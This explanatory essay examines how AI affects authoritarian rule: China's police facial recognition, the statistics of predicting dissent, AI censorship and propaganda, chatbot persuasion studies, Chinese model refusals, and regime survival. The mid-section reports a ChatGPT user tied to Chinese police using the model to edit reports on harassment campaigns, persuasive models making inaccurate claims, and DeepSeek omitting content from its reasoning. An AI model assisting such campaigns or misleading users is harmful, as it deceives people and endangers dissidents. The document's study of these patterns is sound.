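
- A global database of news reports gave them 9,267 incidents of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts.
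- Government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, almost three million contracts in all, included 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.
- A government register listed the new software that 7,837 of these companies had produced.

They compared prefectures (administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings) in three-month periods. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures typically vary), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. The increase came mostly after the unrest and faded within a few quarters.

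Something else, such as an economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so the researchers used the weather to find unrest that happened partly by chance. When people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm over one city may change whether a protest takes place there, but the city's police budget has no influence on the storm. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for those that best predicted unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day when unrest occurred elsewhere in the country. Unrest predicted by the weather was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

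Police hiring also changed, which bears on whether AI lets rulers rely on fewer people. For each standard deviation of extra facial-recognition contracts, a prefecture hired about six fewer police officers the following year, against an average of 59. That estimate is uncertain, but there is firmer evidence that the share of new recruits hired for desk jobs rose, by four or five percentage points. Police seem to have needed fewer people on patrol and more to study what the software found.

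**The effect on unrest.** Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so simply comparing places with a lot of police AI to places with little would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead studied what happened when the weather favoured unrest. If facial recognition works, such weather should lead to less unrest where police already have more of the technology. The percentages below come from dividing the coefficients in their results tables.

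| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 25–29% smaller |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62–70% smaller |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | No clear change |

When the weather was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, a prefecture with an average amount of police AI had roughly 17 extra incidents in a quarter, while one with a standard deviation more police AI had about 13. The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so these increases reflect surges in the places with the most unrest.

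The technology seems to have limited surges in unrest more than it reduced unrest in general. In average weather, unrest differed little with the amount of facial recognition. Prefectures with more of both AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, and less only when conditions were clearly worse than usual. That may be because police bought the most equipment where they expected trouble. The basic estimate for facial recognition alone narrowly misses the 5% standard of statistical significance, but meets it after adjustment for population. The effect is clearest for protests, and is too small to distinguish from chance for public demands.

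Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each prefecture was not random, so prefectures with more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several possible differences. Facial recognition in banks, hospitals and schools did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that well-run local governments buy more technology and have less unrest. Past unrest, the career ambitions of local leaders and police hiring could not explain the result either. These checks make the finding more believable, but an unmeasured difference could still account for some of it.

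The researchers then followed companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with similar unrest. Beraja and colleagues call this a tripling of the likelihood.

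The export result rests on few cases. Only about 1% of the companies with these contracts exported at all between 2014 and 2021, which is unlikely to be more than about a dozen firms. The software result rests on much more data. Together, the two results suggest a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help companies improve it, and better AI helps police control unrest.

Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They could not observe why an agency signed a contract, so they inferred a political motive from the contract's timing. They also could not tell whether work on facial recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

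### Evidence since then

*AI-tocracy* studies facial recognition in the 2010s, and its purchasing data end in 2019, before police could use language models to read messages. The same researchers went on to study China's exports of the technology, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. More recent work on policing inside China describes the tools the authorities have or want but doesn't measure their effects, so it is weaker evidence.

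AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that police in Fujian province have patented a system to detect "potential mass incidents" early by comparing data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports. The patent shows that the authorities want to predict unrest as well as identify people, but it doesn't show whether the system works. Sania and colleagues found little public information about how anyone had tested either the Xinjiang platform or Sfera.

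Surveillance has not ended protest in China. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that people still protest over seized land, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption, and stresses that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Continued protest is compatible with the results of *AI-tocracy*, since a technology can make surges of unrest smaller without preventing them.

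### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that rulers who use AI to predict who is a threat face a *calibration dilemma* that they cannot solve through engineering. The system gives each person something like a score, and somebody must decide what score is high enough to justify action. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people, who may become angry, while raising it flags fewer of them but misses more opponents.

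Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two mistakes, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials in China have to prevent unrest, so they set thresholds low, especially at sensitive times. If this causes a backlash, the central government steps in and loosens control. Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy.

During the pandemic, phones in China showed residents a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. The system sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a practical way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Banners attacking surveillance and the country's "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge that October,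 and protests spread to many cities in November. On 7 December the government announced that it would greatly relax its covid rules. It also punished some protesters and tried to suppress the memory of what had happened.

The episode shows that automated control can anger enough people to threaten a government, but it is weaker evidence for the dilemma. Health codes estimated the risk of infection, not of dissent, and the protesters objected to lockdowns as a whole, including those the system had applied as intended. The economy was also suffering. In Henan, officials misused a working system against people they had already chosen, so a better threshold would have made no difference.

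### A worked example

The statistical part of the argument is easier to test. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 10,000 are organising against the government. A system flags 99% of the organisers and clears 99% of everyone else.

- It correctly flags 9,900 of the 10,000 organisers.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990,000 people, which is 999,900.

Fewer than one in 100 of the people the system flags are organisers. It is accurate by most standards, but harmless people outnumber organisers by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives.

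The government could raise the threshold. How much that would help depends on how the scores vary within each group. If they follow bell curves of equal width, the same system would give these results at different thresholds:

| Share of harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Organisers caught | Organisers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999,000 | 9,996 | 4 |
| 1% | 999,900 | 9,900 | 100 |
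| 0.01% | 9,999 | About 8,250 | About 1,750 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | About 4,600 | About 5,400 |

This example illustrates the calibration dilemma. The government has to miss about 1,650 more organisers to reduce the number of people it wrongly flags from a million to 10,000, and more than half of all organisers to reduce that number to 100.

### Whether better AI would remove the dilemma

Now suppose engineers improve the system so that it still catches 99% of organisers but flags only 0.01% of harmless people. It finds the same 9,900 organisers and wrongly flags about 10,000 people instead of a million. Roughly half of the people it flags are now organisers, and a police force could investigate all 20,000 by hand.

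Better AI may reduce the false-positive rate, and so the number of mistakes, even though organisers would remain just as rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they conclude, from a similar example with 10 threats among a million people, that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. With a lower false-positive rate, governments would still have to choose a threshold, but the choice would matter much less.

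A government could also use a weaker system in stages, screening everyone cheaply and then having a language model study the full records of the million people flagged. If the second check were also 99% accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 9,800 organisers and 10,000 harmless people would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, a journalist who meets activists for work might look suspicious at both stages.

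Starting from known suspects helps even more. Suppose police trace the contacts of known organisers and find 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom are also organisers. The original system, with its 1% error rate, would correctly flag 4,950 of them and wrongly flag only 950 others. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. But finding suspects and predicting dissent are less distinct than they suggest, because each suspect can lead police to a smaller group in which prediction is easier.

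It is unclear whether any system can predict dissent with 99% accuracy. The task differs from facial recognition because a face changes little between photos, while a person may decide to join a protest an hour before it starts. Even a better model cannot predict that decision in advance if the information it would need does not yet exist.

People also adapt to surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe protesters in Hong Kong using masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and people who expect surveillance using coded language or leaving their phones at home. If half of the organisers in the example learned to look like everyone else, the system would catch only 5,000 organisers and still flag a million harmless people. The government could retrain the system, perhaps to treat a phone left at home as suspicious, but many harmless people also leave their phones at home.

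### Rulers who do not mind mistakes

The dilemma also depends on the government wanting to avoid punishing harmless people. A ruler who cares only about catching opponents could choose the lowest threshold and accept the false accusations. Xinjiang's authorities seem to have come close to this. Sania and colleagues report that the signs of criminality used there have included facial expressions and changes in skin pores, and they conclude that powerful surveillance combined with crude rules made mass detention possible.

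Mistakes still use up such a ruler's manpower, but how much depends on what the police do to the people they flag. The imaginary country would have 200,000 police if it had two officers per 1,000 people, the ratio Quinlivan thought an orderly country might need. If an officer spent one day questioning each of the million people flagged, that would occupy about 4,000 officers for a year, or 2% of the force. If the government imprisoned them all and needed one guard for every 10 prisoners, it would need 100,000 guards. A government can therefore frighten far more people by questioning them than it can imprison.

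Mistakes may even help a ruler, because people who fear being caught by mistake will avoid anything that looks suspicious. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power over a population comes from the belief that it sees everything. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching, and expect it to fail once people see the system make obvious errors. But people may still be deterred when they know the system is unreliable, because opposing the government remains dangerous. In the example, an organiser has a 99% chance of being caught and a harmless person has a 1% chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer.

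When a government wrongly flags harmless people as likely dissidents, who they are probably matters more than how many there are. Detentions in Xinjiang fell mainly on a minority that had little power over the national government. Health codes affected the general population, including workers the economy needed and people who could protest in several cities at once. Rulers can ignore false positives among people whose cooperation they do not need, and that group may grow if AI replaces more workers and soldiers. For now, false positives are a real problem for most governments that try to predict dissent across a whole population, but this gives little protection to an isolated minority.

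Once protest becomes large enough, identifying people matters less than having the force to stop them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that rulers with better surveillance still depend on people to carry out repression. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women continued to defy it and that millions of people joined an uprising in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

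## Censorship, persuasion and what rulers fail to learn

Language models can help a government produce propaganda, delete what people write and control what chatbots tell users. This could make opposition harder to organise. It may also leave rulers badly informed, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions, and officials and AI systems then learn from what those people pretend to think.

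### Removing speech

China's government leaves most online censorship to private companies, which must delete banned material from their platforms or risk fines and closure. The work is labour-intensive. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the wider industry that monitors public opinion employs tens of thousands of people. It also describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for a language model to sort sensitive content into 38 categories and rank it. The leak is good evidence that someone in China was building such a system, but the instructions don't show how accurately a model follows them.

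A government can't order foreign platforms to delete posts as it can domestic ones, but it can try to trick them into restricting its critics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to these reports, operators posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also suggested that some complaints about dissidents included AI-generated screenshots as false evidence. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

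### Producing propaganda

The same user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports mentioned that police teams had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that no foreign company could stop them from using.

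AI had not replaced the people who ran these operations. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Automation may reduce the number of operators needed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage activity across several social media platforms.

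Most of the posts reached few people. One police unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. No video that OpenAI found on one of the anti-Takaichi YouTube channels had more than four views. A Russian case in the same report helps explain why. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and different accounts posted six of them. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57. AI makes propaganda easy to write but does not supply an audience. Rulers who control their country's television and social media already have one, so the poor results abroad don't show that AI propaganda would fail at home.

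### How persuasive a chatbot can be

Unlike a social media post, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities, is the largest study of whether conversations with chatbots change political opinions. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for two to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, including healthcare, immigration and taxation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the study measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

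| What the researchers measured | Effect on agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| Estimated effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions | 15.9 |
| The same combination, among people who disagreed at first | 26.5 |
| Gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Gain from ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
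| Gain from personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Models given a person's age, ideology, party and reasons for an opinion were barely more persuasive than models given no personal information. This gives little support to the idea that governments can make propaganda much stronger by using surveillance data, though the models were not given anything as detailed as a police file.

A government would not need a frontier model to persuade people either. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

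The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

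In those experiments, AI also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

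These participants were paid volunteers in a democracy, discussing ordinary policy questions with no reason to fear giving the wrong answer. SiliconANGLE's *Studies find AI chatbots have the persuasive power to change political opinions* (2025) describes a companion study that covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In an autocracy, people might distrust a government chatbot and pretend to agree with it, but censorship could also make persuasion last longer by keeping opposing arguments from them. The British results can't show which effect would be larger, or whether people would spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot without being paid.

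### What Chinese chatbots refuse to do

A government that controls chatbots can also influence people who use them for other things and don't intend to discuss politics. China's August 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* counts 611 services that had registered with the internet regulator by November 2025. The regulator also enforces the rules after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

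Pan and Xu (2026) describe that campaign in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused no more than 3% of the time. The Chinese model that refused least often was released before the rules took effect. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

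The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weak technology can't explain most of the gap on sensitive ones. But Pan and Xu compared models that differed in many ways, and they do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolate the political pattern better. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to give one for Chinese cities.

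| Type of request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 24% refused | 42% refused |
| Organises other people | 54% refused | 66% refused |

The models refused more often to help organise people in support of the government than to help criticise it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism and concentrated on removing posts that could bring people together. A crowd can be dangerous to a ruler whatever its slogans, because the people in it learn how many others will turn out.

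Counting refusals can miss a lot of censorship. In Chinese, the same models often avoided the request without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found few outright refusals by DeepSeek, but many final answers that omitted sensitive material included in its written reasoning.

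Western models behave similarly, but to a lesser degree. Liu and colleagues found that four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship everywhere, mostly on topics sensitive to the developer's home audience.

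### State media in the training data

Governments can influence chatbots they do not regulate. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where state media is free to read, plentiful and repetitive, while many independent newspapers charge for access. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this affects chatbots' answers.

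The researchers first searched a public training dataset for text that matched articles scripted or selected by China's propaganda authorities. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.6% of the Chinese-language part of the dataset and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

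The researchers then further trained an open-weight American model on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers had a weaker effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

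Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with all the answers translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. Models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to governments with less press freedom, in a comparison of 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language.

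The extra training shows that scripted news can change a model, but it only approximates how companies build commercial models. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The risk is probably greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### Learning from frightened people

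Such influence may also harm the government that exerts it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' ideologies and fantasies. Without the elections, free press and open argument that expose mistakes in a democracy, an autocracy has fewer ways to notice that its data is wrong, and its leaders may be the last to find out. This problem differs from the calibration dilemma, which arises even when a system's data is accurate.

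More data may not show a government how many people oppose it. Suppose 40% of people do, but only one in 20 of them dares to write so. The government sees criticism from 2% of the population, the same as it would see if 4% opposed it and half of them spoke up. Even if it read every post in the country, it could not tell whether the true figure was 4% or 40%.

The political scientist Eddie Yang, who also worked on the study of state media, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Yang's paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tests it with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased. The loss was greater in crises, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix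 it. In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), a co-author of *Spirals of Delusion* described that essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's work as a real test of them.

Yang also found that data from freer countries improved the censorship. That exception matters more now that models learn from text from all over the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that posts from X or Facebook could supply examples of dissent that Chinese platforms lack, though they may not match how people inside China discuss politics. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that modern models can already handle the task. They asked four Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, and three correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests that made no attempt to mobilise people. Those requests were clearly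 worded, however, whereas real users keep inventing puns and euphemisms that a censor has to recognise before they spread.

Recognising expressed dissent is easier than knowing how much dissent people are hiding. Data from other countries can help with recognition, but it contains no record of what frightened people have left unsaid.

### Private messages and behaviour

Rulers might avoid the problem by ignoring public speech and studying what people do in private. Someone who praises the government online may complain to a friend, and language models make it easy to read such messages where the state can get them. Questions put to chatbots are another source. Waight and colleagues found real users asking political questions in Chinese, and a company can still record a question that its chatbot refuses to answer. Liu and colleagues argue that broad refusals deprive rulers of useful information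 about grievances, but rulers lose less if officials can read the questions the chatbot refused to answer.

Private data reflects what people really think only while they believe it is private. If police arrest someone over a message to a friend, everyone who hears about it has a reason to be more careful. A government could read messages secretly and use them only to measure the public mood, but then it could not act against the opponents it found. Security agencies whose job is to prevent unrest are unlikely to show that restraint for long.

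Behaviour is harder to fake than speech. People who distrust the government's economic promises may withdraw their savings or move money abroad, even if they applaud at meetings. Electricity use and satellite images can reveal that a local official has exaggerated factory output. Data like this could be much better than speech for judging whether a policy works, and AI could help rulers check reports that their subordinates have reason to falsify.

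It is less useful for judging loyalty, because people's behaviour can have other motives. A family might withdraw its savings to buy a flat, and a worker might attend a party rally because the employer keeps a list. More importantly, protesters, like officers during a coup, act on what they expect others to do. Someone who would join a crowd of 100,000 but not one of 100 behaves like a loyal citizen until the larger crowd appears. Yang's finding that AI performs worse in crises is consistent with this, although it concerns censorship rather than forecasts of revolt.

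### Survival and error

Rulers can stop people from organising by blocking petitions, removing calls to protest and driving critics off social media, even when they are badly mistaken about public opinion. The Chinese models' emphasis on censoring collective action suits this purpose well. AI censorship is therefore likely to help rulers stay in power in the short run, even if it makes them less well informed.

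*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him. The dictator therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a serious mistake more likely. AI might weaken that trade-off if an AI adviser could be both obedient and highly competent. But an adviser trained on the government's own propaganda, or trained by officials to avoid unwelcome answers, would make the same mistakes as a loyal but incompetent minister. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for private use, but would still have to believe it when it contradicted all his other advisers.

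A ruler can make a mistake that is disastrous for the population and still keep power. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a mass famine, but the Communist Party continued to rule China. AI could make such outcomes more common if it protected a government from protest while giving it false information about the country.

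## Whether AI could make a dictatorship last

AI might help a government survive a protest or a famine without helping it survive for a century. Three claims are easy to confuse: that AI makes repression cheaper, that it makes dictatorships last longer, and that it could make one permanent.

The best-supported claim is that AI makes repression cheaper. The evidence includes smaller surges of unrest in Chinese prefectures with more facial recognition. But those data cover a single regime that stayed in power throughout, so they can't show whether AI makes regimes last longer. Cheaper repression might not prolong a regime, since a ruler could spend the savings on repressing more people and make more enemies. The claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is based on reasoning about what systems that no one has built could do.

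### What it means to last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, and one autocratic regime can replace another, as when clerics took over from Iran's monarchy in 1979.

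| What lasts | Typical length |
|---|---|
| A leader, until removal | About 7 years |
| A regime | 14 years |
| Unbroken autocracy, under one regime or several | 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset |

AI might keep a country autocratic for longer even if its rulers fell as often as before, because officers who overthrow a ruler inherit the government's cameras, databases and drones. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded already led to another autocracy.

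### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | About 1 in a million | Practically none |
| 4% | 1.7% | Practically none |
| 2% | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

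The top three rates are within the range seen historically. A median life of 14 years implies about a 5% chance of ending each year. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly rate at about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies, though their data covered only 19 monarchies.

Halving a regime's yearly chance of falling from 4% to 2% makes it almost eight times as likely to last a century, but seven out of eight such regimes would still fall within that time. AI could therefore make dictatorships last much longer without making them close to permanent. A regime would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if its yearly chance of falling were about 0.07%, roughly a seventieth of the historical rate.

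A few regimes will last a long time by luck. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, since 1948. If 100 regimes each had a 4% chance of falling every year, about four would last that long, so the family's survival is weak evidence that it has found a method others could copy.

The formula also assumes the danger stays constant. A researcher in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) describes the early years of one-man rule as unstable, because the leader has not yet purged rivals or guarded against coups. Leaders who have held power for 20 years are more likely to die in office. An old regime may therefore be safer than average.

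Uncertainty about AI matters even more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves a regime's yearly risk of collapse at 4%, and a 10% chance that it cuts the risk to 0.1%. The regime's overall chance of lasting a century is then about 11%, most of it from the unlikely case. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 4%, nearly all of it from that case. The records of ordinary dictatorships can't show whether such a large cut is possible.

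80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024) lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: defeat from outside, resistance from within and failed succession. In a given year, a regime might have a 1% chance of falling to a foreign enemy, a 2% chance of falling to domestic opponents and a 1% chance of collapsing in a failed succession. If AI removed every domestic opponent, the regime would still have a 2% chance of falling each year. To reduce its yearly risk to 0.1%, it would have to eliminate almost all of the danger from all three.

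### Defeat from outside

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy and imperial Japan, but ordinary dictatorships rarely end this way. Geddes and colleagues list three that collapsed because of foreign occupation (the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003), not counting cases in which foreign troops joined domestic opponents.

AI would protect a dictatorship from invasion if it gave the regime a military lead, or at least made an attack too damaging for the attacker. According to 80,000 Hours, a state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or force them to obey by threatening to. It could then watch other countries for technology that might endanger its position, and destroy it early.

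A dictatorship would need that lead over the countries most likely to attack it. American companies have the best models, so a dictatorship elsewhere could easily face an enemy with better AI than its own. A regime that ran its police and army on networked AI would also give foreign hackers a way to disable both at once. Countries that expected a dictatorship to gain an unbeatable lead would have a reason to attack before it did.

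AI could also change how often dictators start wars. Geddes and colleagues find that in personalist dictatorships, where one person controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders who lose power face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. Several studies they cite suggest that fear of such punishment makes dictators more likely to start wars. A ruler whom AI had made safe at home would have less reason to fear punishment, but might still attack a stronger neighbour because of bad information.

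### Resistance from within

Most threats to a regime come from inside the country, often from inside the government. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents data on more than 1,900 democratic and autocratic regimes between 1789 and 2016. The two most common ways these regimes ended were coups and changes of system guided by the people in power.

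AI could help a ruler most against coups, if it replaced the soldiers and officials who might turn against the government. Surveillance could also make it harder for plotters to find one another. According to Geddes and colleagues, force, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, brought down more than 80% of the personalist regimes that ended and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes that ended.

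But an automated state could be easier to take over. A plotter who seized the ruler's control over the AI would also gain control of the army, without having to win over its officers one by one. Opponents can use AI too, for example to plan campaigns, translate messages and find weaknesses in government software. These uses would help them less where the government controls the internet and most of the country's compute.

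Surveillance does little to protect a dictatorship from a leader who wants reform. Mikhail Gorbachev was head of the Soviet Communist Party when he loosened its control, and the security services worked for him. Geddes and colleagues find that nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that fell to force. Their figures do not adjust for other differences between the countries, so the peaceful endings may not explain the gap. Still, even if cameras and drones stopped every coup and uprising, dictatorships could end in the ways that democracy has most often followed.

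### Failed succession

A dictator's death might seem to be the regime's weakest moment. Naming an heir creates a rival, so many rulers avoid it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives these results:

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
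|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The comparison exaggerates how safe these deaths are for the regime, because the other exits include coups and revolts, which often remove the regime as well as the leader. If the median regime lasts 14 years, an average regime would have about a 95% chance of surviving any given year and a 78% chance of surviving five. A natural death therefore seems to make the following year more dangerous, but five years later the regime is about as likely to be in power as any other. Rulers who die in office have held power for an average of 16 years, so their regimes may already have been unusually stable.

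When a dictator dies, his allies usually have good reasons to stick together. After Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, his allies passed over the chairman of the Senate, who was next in line under the constitution, and the prime minister took power without a struggle. A regime is more likely to collapse if it has no strong party or army to manage the succession. Good Authority reports that 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions.

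Succession seems to do more to soften totalitarian rule than to end it. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2005 that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. The Communist Party stayed in power after both deaths.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian state could last much longer if it reliably chose committed successors. But such a state will fall behind freer countries unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, and what these leaders learn may weaken their commitment. AI could ease this problem by studying foreign technology in their place, although models trained on foreign text also absorb foreign political ideas.

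Rulers have long looked for ways to live longer. Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young people for this purpose, according to 80,000 Hours. The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. If AI sped up medical research, some might rule for even longer.

AI could also make successions more violent. If the armed forces obey one named person, that person's death leaves them without a commander, and whoever gets control of them first takes full power. Allies who now support a new leader to protect their own positions would have less reason to do so if AI had already taken over their jobs.

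### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's communist movement, captured Cambodia's capital in April 1975. It emptied the cities, abolished money and forced most people into farm labour. In less than four years, about a quarter of the population died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital two weeks later.

The Khmer Rouge repressed Cambodians with guns, informers and paper files. More efficient surveillance would have helped the regime little, because it had enough young followers who were willing to kill and its leaders tolerated huge numbers of false accusations.

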